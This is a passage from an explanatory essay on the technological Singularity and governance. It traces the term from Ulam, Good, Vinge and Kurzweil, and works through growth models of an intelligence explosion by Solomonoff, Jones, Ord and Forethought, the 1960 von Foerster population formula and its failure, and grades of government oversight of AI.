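# The Technological Singularity and the Limits of Governance

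## What the Singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological Singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer human affairs as they did before. In most versions, computing drives the change, and the decisive event is building machines more intelligent than any human. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, for instance by growing without limit, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology adopted the term in the second half of the twentieth century and have since used it for at least three different claims.

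Those claims matter for government because lawmakers rely largely on predicting what they will need to regulate. A legislature that writes rules for new drugs has some idea of what drug companies will be able to do over the next ten years. If a Singularity made such predictions impossible, it is not obvious what governments should do. Some people who accept the claim think that nothing would work, some want to bring all developers under one authority, and some want to keep power dispersed so that no single mistake affects everyone.

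### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, a founder of computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and its effects on human life. The world seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. Ulam was summarizing the conversation in one sentence, not quoting von Neumann, and the summary contains nothing about intelligent machines. The obituary also describes von Neumann's mixed record as a forecaster. He predicted the political events before the Second World War remarkably well, but then wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely soon after it.

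The adjective "essential" may matter. Near an essential singularity, a mathematical function behaves wildly, coming arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of simply climbing towards infinity. Von Neumann certainly knew this technical meaning, though he may not have intended it in conversation. If he did, he was describing a future too erratic to extrapolate rather than a curve that turns vertical.

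In a 1959 lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine (Pablo Stafforini reproduces the passage on his website). Good said that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and declared that human survival depended on building one early. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would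 therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vinge (1993) printed that last condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Kurzweil (2005) ended the quotation just before it in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. The missing clause is the most important part of the passage for governance, because Good made the whole benefit depend on control and expected to learn the method of control from the machine itself. He also admitted that he could see little beyond the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

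The modern use of the word comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces the passage. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he cited the difficulty science-fiction writers already faced. They could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, he argued, and anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

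In his 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge turned this observation into an argument. Animals can adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such experiments at much higher speeds would make the new era as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. These machines might also create still more intelligent successors in even less time. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four possible routes to it: artificial intelligence, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links with computers close enough to make people superhumanly intelligent, and biological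 improvements to the human brain.

Vinge knew of Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had meant something different from his own idea. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that both men expected a situation nobody could know in advance, but that von Neumann attributed it to technological progress in general, while he attributed it to the creation of something smarter than people. Without superhuman minds, he wrote in the 1993 essay, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He called a mind "weakly" superhuman if it was of human quality but ran a million times faster, and "strongly" superhuman if it was of a better kind. He doubted that a speeded-up dog would reach any human insight after a thousand years of thought. The distinction affects how far prediction is limited, because a patient human could in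 principle follow the reasoning of a weakly superhuman mind.

Other people were already using the word more loosely. A 1989 story in the magazine *Analog* describes the Singularity as the time when the effort to keep up with technological change will overwhelm people. This description is about the pace of change and doesn't mention a superior mind. It is closer than anything in Vinge to the complaint that lawmakers now make about technology.

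The American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast in his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he dates to 1989, that machines far more intelligent than people would appear in the first half of the twenty-first century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the methods developed at one stage to create the next. He added that success attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate itself, and that when one method runs out, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do, another replaces it. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of 2000. The essay calls the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history" and says progress will "literally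 get out of our control". Kurzweil later recalled that at the time of his first book he had found it hard to see past the arrival of such machines, but by 2001 he insisted that people can already make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity".

He could hold both views because he expected people to merge with their machines. The 2005 chapter describes the Singularity as a period of rapid and irreversible change, with growth so steep that it looks vertical, though it stays mathematically finite. It would look like a rupture only to "unenhanced biological humanity", since Kurzweil expects everybody else to grow smarter along with the technology. He credits von Neumann with the idea that progress is exponential, though Ulam's sentence mentions only acceleration. He illustrates a singularity with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero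 from above. Mathematicians call that a pole, a much tamer kind of singularity than the essential singularity in the obituary.

By 2024 the Singularity had come to be defined as the merger of humans with AI. In its description of *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's most recent book on the subject, Penguin looks forward to people connecting their brains directly with AI and enhancing their intelligence a millionfold, and adds, "This is the Singularity." This meaning is closer to an improvement in human abilities than to Vinge's, which was a point beyond which the future can't be foreseen.

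### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the mixture of claims annoying and tried to separate them. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted writers on the Singularity into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each. The schools are Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, which correspond to the acceleration claim, the prediction-limit claim and the intelligence explosion in the table.

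| Claim | Core version | Strong version | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Prediction limit | Technology that improves on human intelligence will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything after the creation of minds smarter than human | Vinge |
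| Intelligence explosion | Minds that technology has improved can improve the technology further, which closes a loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The strong prediction limit rests on an analogy with chess. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, to predict its moves. The strong intelligence explosion rests on an analogy with nuclear chain reactions, which grow if each fission sets off more than one other and die away if it sets off fewer.

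Yudkowsky concluded that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong prediction limit, because it requires predicting what a superior mind will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would improve chips faster than Moore's law predicts.

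Each claim could also be true without the other two. Human engineers with ordinary tools might keep speeding up progress for a century, along curves anyone could extrapolate, and never build a mind greater than their own, which is roughly Vinge's glut of riches. Or a laboratory might, after decades of slow and even slowing work, produce one superhuman machine that could not improve itself but whose decisions people still could not understand. An intelligence explosion does not require earlier acceleration, since progress could be slow until machines began improving themselves.

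Vinge doesn't fit neatly into any one of Yudkowsky's three categories, because his 1993 essay has traces of all of them. He estimates when superhuman intelligence will arrive largely from the steady trend in computer hardware, as Kurzweil does, and he expects ever quicker generations of machines, as in Good's explosion. He told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview that Elon University excerpts, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", but two years earlier he had described superhuman minds that communicate at enormous bandwidth and whose selves can merge and be copied. Vinge and Kurzweil therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both use hardware trends to predict the Singularity's approach, but only Kurzweil thinks the trends remain a guide after it.

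Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later distinguished an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" version that needs AI to improve chip production as well. These differ in speed because building a chip factory takes longer than training a new model.

The term is still ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, and he also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. In Yudkowsky's division, this is a claim about acceleration, but a listener who had learned the word from Vinge would have taken it to mean that the human era was over.

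### From the claim to an argument about government

The argument about governance draws on these claims without keeping them apart. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Technological progress is accelerating and will go on accelerating.
2. People cannot foresee its results.
3. The institutions that make and enforce rules cannot adapt fast enough to keep up.

The last premise describes what lawyers and policy scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Neither Vinge's claim nor Kurzweil's establishes this premise, because it depends on the speed of government as well as the speed of technology. It would be false if governments learned to keep pace, perhaps with the help of the same machines.

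The other two premises partly conflict. In its strong form, the acceleration premise holds that progress follows smooth curves that date each new technology, which undermines much of the premise that the results are unforeseeable. A very weak form doesn't support the argument either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* says it is not particularly controversial that technology will progress at an accelerating rate for some time, and notes that exponential growth is the standard model in economics. But steady exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and governments have lived with something like it since the Industrial Revolution. The argument needs progress that is too fast for the law to keep up with and still too irregular to forecast.

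The Singularity claim also needs to specify why people cannot foresee the results. If new technologies arrive too quickly for anyone to study them, slowing development would restore some foresight. But if minds greater than human produce those technologies, a slowdown gives people more time before such minds exist and may help very little afterwards.

Even if all three premises hold, they do not settle what a government should do. Each policy conclusion depends on a further assumption. Those who conclude that nothing can be done assume that no authority could enforce restraint. Vinge, the standard example, thought automation so valuable to competitors that a ban would only determine who got it first. Those who favour giving one authority power over all developers assume that the damage could be irreversible and that such an authority could hold back developers who would otherwise race. The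 AI researcher Goertzel (2015), in the review essay *Superintelligence*, reads the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with the work restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers. Those who favour dispersed control argue that if nobody can foresee the results, a central authority cannot either, and that many independent developers, states and institutions that check one another will at least not all make the same mistake at once.

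One can also reject the argument at the acceleration premise. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book, the historian Michael Bess objects that the exponential growth Kurzweil describes is unsustainable in practice and that taking it literally quickly leads to absurdity. Vinge himself described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off, and the world would have some very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, but that it would also be an end of progress. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" Without a Singularity, legislators would still have hard problems with AI, but they would have time to work on them.

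Much of the disagreement over central oversight arises because the phrase covers everything from a requirement to fill in a form to a world government. A person can consistently favour the first and fear the second, so it helps to separate four grades of oversight by the powers each confers.

Compulsory reporting gives an authority only information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. National licensing also gives an authority the power to refuse permission. For example, nobody in the United States may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

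An international treaty body works across borders, but only as far as states have consented. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in countries that have accepted its safeguards. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but it has no force of its own to stop one. A world authority, the highest grade, would make decisions for every state, with or without that state's consent. No such body exists for any technology. The United States proposed something close to it in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activity and licensed the rest, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator.

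## The case that progress will run away

People who expect runaway progress rely on the feedback loop in Good's 1965 argument, in which machines design better machines. Without an equation, it is hard to tell an explosion from a process that speeds up for a while and then dies away. Computer scientists and economists have since worked out mathematically what would have to be true for progress to run away, though this doesn't prove that it will.

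### The growth equation

Let A stand for the ability of AI systems, leaving open for now how anyone would measure it. The usual starting point, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which ability, A, grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p, which Ord writes as r, measures how strongly present ability feeds into further growth. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential, like money at compound interest. The percentage rate falls as A rises if p is below 1, but keeps climbing if p is above 1, in which case A reaches infinity at a finite date.

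Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| Year | A if p = 1 | A if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. With p = 1, every doubling takes about seven years, and A needs 46 years to reach 100. Yet in year 5 the two curves are still so close that rough measurements might not distinguish them.

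Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Biologists describe bacteria in a fresh dish with an exponential curve, knowing that the dish will fill up, and the curve is useful until it does. Those who use the equation with p above 1 similarly claim that it could fit a large part of the rise before something stops it.

### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of learning, gave an early version of the argument, with dates, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the pace depended on the size of the computer science community, in which he thought at most several thousand people did the creative work. Once there were enough human-level machines to match that community, the halving time would fall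 to two years, and it would keep shrinking as the machines multiplied.

He wrote c for the size of the community, people and machines together, and x for the computing power a dollar buys. Spending at a rate R adds machines at the rate dc/dt = Rx, while x grows at a percentage rate proportional to c. Together, the two equations make c grow at a rate that rises with c², which is the p = 2 case again with a constant added. At the highest of the three spending levels he tried, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one. In this model, cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait only about five times longer.

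Ord simplifies the model by having machines do all the work of improving computers. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one, because the machine researchers now run twice as fast. The third takes half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are no longer valid. He questioned whether the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, since the fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in eleven years. By his cost estimates, those years would begin in about 2025, provided that people had worked out by then how to build human-level machines.

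### What happens when ideas get harder to find

Solomonoff's model is generous in one respect. Engineers have needed more and more people to keep computers improving at the same rate, and his equations make no allowance for this. Economists do allow for it. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of technological growth whose central equation, as Ord sets it out, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many produce less than twice as much. If λ were 0.5, it would take four times as many researchers to double the output. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

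With a fixed number of researchers, the power of A in this equation is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by adding population growth to the model. Better technology had supported a larger population, and the extra researchers made up for the problems getting harder.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose machines do all the research and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. A fixed stock of computing power C then amounts to L = CA researchers, since doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. Putting CA in place of L gives

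dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Because δC^λ is constant, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. Equivalently, p is above 1 exactly when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. Estimates of r for AI software fall both above and below 1.

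Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with an imaginary laboratory. Its hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. The dividing line is twice as many papers each time, at which every doubling takes two months.

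In Jones's terms, λ is 1 in both cases because the AI researchers never duplicate work. The number of papers needed grows faster in the fizzle, so β is about 1.6 there and about 0.6 in the explosion. This makes p about 0.4 for the fizzle and 1.4 for the explosion. A modest difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find therefore determines whether progress fizzles or explodes.

Ord points out a gap in the derivation. If A is efficiency, the model describes a labour explosion, with ever more copies of the same mind, and not an intelligence explosion. In Vinge's terms, it covers only "weakly" superhuman minds. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more effective. That is reasonable, but it means nobody has yet written down the model that Good's argument needs.

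### Kurzweil's double exponential

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, ordinary exponential growth sits on a knife edge. If p is 1.001, A becomes infinite in the end. Other equations leave more room between the two. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred

dA/dt = kA log A

Ord arrived at the same equation before discovering that Kurzweil had used it, and gives the same justification. He argues that total output is the number of researchers multiplied by what each contributes, and that each contributes slightly more as the community grows because researchers learn from one another.

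The result is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and k is again 0.1 a year, A is about 6.6 after ten years, 168 after twenty and 1.1 million after thirty. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Kurzweil thought the long-run data already showed this pattern, and he couldn't see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

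Ord's main contribution is to show that this kind of growth is more than a curiosity once we account for how long the feedback takes. It looks like a curiosity if we treat the feedback as continuous, because a little duplicated effort, or a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas, is enough to turn A log A into something slower.

### The time each generation takes

The equations so far assume that any gain in ability instantly speeds up research. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with the spread of diseases and with nuclear chain reactions. He compares the process to the howl of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the sound would grow in steps of about a tenth of a second, which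 is short enough for a continuous equation to describe the growth well enough, but in AI research the steps may last months or years.

The p = 2 example shows the effect. If improvements arrive once a year, each adding 0.1A², A is only about 6 in year 10, when the continuous equation reaches infinity. By year 15 it is above 16,000. A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps come before it and each adds a finite amount, but people would still live through a more than 2,000-fold increase in five years.

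Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for singular growth when progress comes in steps. Ability goes to infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
2. The gains, added up over all the generations, have no upper limit.

Generation times of 1, ½, ¼ and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other, and shortening the generations matters far more than enlarging the gains. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times shrink in that slower way while each generation multiplies ability by 2^A, which is very rapid improvement, but there is still no singularity. In another, the generation times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01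 for the nth generation, and the gains shrink as 1/n, yet ability goes to infinity.

Solomonoff's idea passes this test because each doubling of computing speed shortens the time to the next. According to Ord, Moravec later found that it would pass even if speed grew much more slowly. It would be enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, but not for it to be only n times as fast.

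Eth and Davidson describe a similar route for software. If new algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could use part of the gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to train a system ten times larger. If it could repeat this indefinitely, training time would approach zero.

Ord accepts the logic but expects the generation time to reach a minimum. Engineers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. Eth and Davidson don't claim that the series could go on forever either. So the serious version of the claim is about super-exponential growth that lasts for a limited period. On Ord's analysis, this is also the default outcome once growth becomes faster than exponential.

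He sketches how this might go if each generation improves ability by the same proportion. At first people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed. As machines take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once machines do all the work and the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off. As an invented example, if each generation doubles ability and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold to about 4,000-fold a year and stays there until ability nears the ceiling.

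That ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. Progress might stop at the best possible silicon chip or neural network, or because training data lack information that people have never put into words. The mathematics of the explosion does not support the assumption, often made in discussions of superintelligence, that the machine would know and be able to do nearly everything.

The equations also don't specify what A measures. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same history shows exponential growth when measured by the odds of winning. Whether progress is super-exponential can therefore depend on the measure chosen. Even an infinite value may be harmless. If A is the average time between failures on some task, it becomes infinite once a system stops making mistakes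 on that task. The growth equation is therefore most persuasive when A measures something that speeds up research, such as the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run.

### Software, chips and factories

How short a generation can get depends on what the machines are improving. Forethought's "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" describes three feedback loops and measures their possible gains in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted upwards for better algorithms.

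| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI laboratories on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a leading model, less for later adjustments | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | About a millionfold |
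| Chip production | Mining, building and running chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | About 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then the building of factories. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can collect data on their own employees' work. Chip researchers work outside those laboratories, often learn their craft from one another in person, and need physical experiments. Robots that can build a factory are even further off.

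The software feedback loop is the quickest but also the most likely to fizzle. Forethought gives software alone only about an even chance of accelerating, but thinks chip production is very likely to accelerate, leaving aside regulation and war. Production is likely to accelerate because, if robots can make everything that goes into a robot, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they can build more, even without new ideas. Any improvement in their design then makes growth faster than exponential, unless raw materials become too hard to extract.

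Progress could speed up in several ways. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design accelerates by itself, so progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and picks up as factories multiply. In a bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until hardware advances. In a rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting machines then shorten the delays in the other feedback loops.

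These situations are very different for a government. New mines, power stations and chip factories would be visible years in advance and would involve many countries, including the Gulf states and China. A software explosion could happen inside the existing data centres of one company, most likely an American one.

### A century in a decade

Very fast progress may not require an accelerating software loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that growth in machine labour alone would be enough.

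They begin by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. The world's human research effort grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work, and estimate that on the trends of early 2025 it would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human total. This estimate combines two trends. The efficiency of running models was improving about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold. AI's growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but it would account for nearly all the growth in the total once AI contributed as much as people.

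In their cautious case, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this parity arrives just as developers run out of electricity for bigger training runs, that no software loop exists, and that the other trends slow down somewhat. Over the ten years after parity, algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient and the computing power for running models grows a thousandfold, so research effort grows ten-million-fold. Like Jones, they allow for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find. They calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or not quite one doubling a year. The growth in their cautious case is enough for more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

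The obvious objection is that thinking is only part of research. Drug trials can't be rushed, and particle physicists need accelerators. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by raising the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which the cautious case still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. They expect abundant machine labour to make each experiment far more informative, to reuse old data and to replace some experiments with simulations. They add that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply the century of progress even if medicine made none. But a century of progress made mostly in fields that need no laboratories would look little like the twentieth century, their standard of comparison.

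Another weak point is the improvement in algorithms. The cautious case allows for a 10,000-fold rise in efficiency while training runs stay the same size, but Eth and Davidson warn that past gains may have come partly from using more and more hardware for experiments. If algorithms did not improve, the thousandfold growth in computing power would roughly meet the needs of the basic calculation but fall well short of the 10,000-fold gain allowed for in the cautious case. Some of the new hardware could run experiments, so the actual outcome is presumably somewhere in between. The argument is therefore weaker than the comparison of ten million with 600 suggests, but it is still serious.

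The case also requires machines to match human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades and possible well within one. They don't treat a software feedback loop as inevitable, and their footnotes cite the photocopier as a loop that failed. The Xerox 914 of 1959 presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next copier a little faster, but this did not lead to runaway progress.

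If research speeds up this much, they expect industry to follow. Human labour has always limited how fast factories could multiply, and robots could remove that limit. Output could then double every few years or even every few months. In 2025 they judged the best general-purpose robots about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", so this growth would start slowly.

### Why a finite explosion would still matter

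Governments could fall behind even if progress never became infinite. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. A bill that took two years to pass would become law after twenty years' worth of change.

To convey what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that those involved would have taken a different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

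If everything sped up equally, history would just happen faster. But people would still think and talk at the old speed, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a normal century in which everybody is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

Solomonoff had the same worry in 1985. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, the hydrogen bomb, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He hoped intelligent machines would explain the new technologies and predict the effects of policies, but he wasn't sure people would use the help wisely.

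Some rules would fail even if officials worked quickly. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for regulating AI depend on computing power, for instance by requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount. If software improves fast enough, a developer can build a dangerous system with less than that amount. Software could improve this fast for a while even if progress later fizzled. If it first doubled its output in a month and each later doubling took 35 per cent longer than the one before, the same chips would do about thirty times as much within a year.

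Ord also warns that fast growth turns a lead of a few months into a large difference in ability, which makes it more likely that one developer gains a permanent lead. And when each new system is a big jump from the last, society has fewer chances to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the longest stages of training. Compulsory reporting, the mildest of the four grades of oversight, would let a regulator see whether those times were getting shorter.

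## The case that progress will not run away, and what has been measured

Most sceptics accept the mathematics of the growth equation but doubt that p will stay above 1 for long enough to matter. They point out that earlier curves that looked like runaway growth later slowed, that new ideas take more and more effort to find, that research uses up chips and experiments, and that people are slow to take up new tools. There are data behind each objection and most of the replies.

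### A population curve that broke

In 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula for the number of people in the world that goes to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Its authors were Heinz von Foerster, an expert in cybernetics, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Crowding slows the growth of most species, but they argued that human beings communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and arrived at

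N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The formula solves the growth equation, with the number of people in place of AI ability and p at about 2. The authors gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. According to *Time* (1960), von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. Solomonoff later did not believe in the infinity in his own work either.

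For the middle of 2000, the formula gives 7.0 billion people. The real population was a little over 6.1 billion, so the formula was about 14 per cent too high, a fairly small error for a forecast made forty years earlier. Its forecasts for later years were badly wrong.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
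| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.8% |
| 2011 | 12 | 7.0 | 6.4% |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 | 23% |

In the autumn of 2026, the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* put the population at about 8.3 billion.

The last column shows why the failure took so long to appear. Real growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7 per cent. The population was therefore ahead of schedule, and it stayed ahead for another 25 years while its growth rate fell. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the population fell behind the formula in about 1993, though *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, has it still ahead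 in 1994.

Von Foerster and his students had misread the cause of the population boom. Death rates, especially among children, were falling thanks to better health care and nutrition, and they could not keep falling at the same pace forever, as the demographer Dean Spears explains in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). Families then had fewer children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut that von Foerster's group had recommended.

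Later fits gave different dates. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, moved the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, and took the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the world was already entering a new regime. Yakovenko's fit puts the singularity in 2030, but it holds only for data from 1700 to 2000. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, and the speed of growth roughly quadrupled around the start of the Industrial Revolution. The single formula for two thousand years captured neither this acceleration nor the slowdown since 1970.

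People can accept all of this and still expect an intelligence explosion. The loop between population and technology in Jones's model weakened when people who could have afforded larger families chose smaller ones. AI research has no obvious equivalent of that choice, since a company that can profitably run more machine researchers will presumably do so. The broken curve therefore doesn't prove that an AI loop would break too, but it does defeat the argument that growth will keep accelerating because it has done so for centuries. It also shows that a total can stay on a runaway curve long after its growth rate has started to fall.

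### S-curves and the wider economy

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, regards population as the normal case. In his view, what looks like exponential growth is usually the lower part of an S-curve, which rises steeply, passes a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The standard S-curve comes from an equation by the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre Verhulst:

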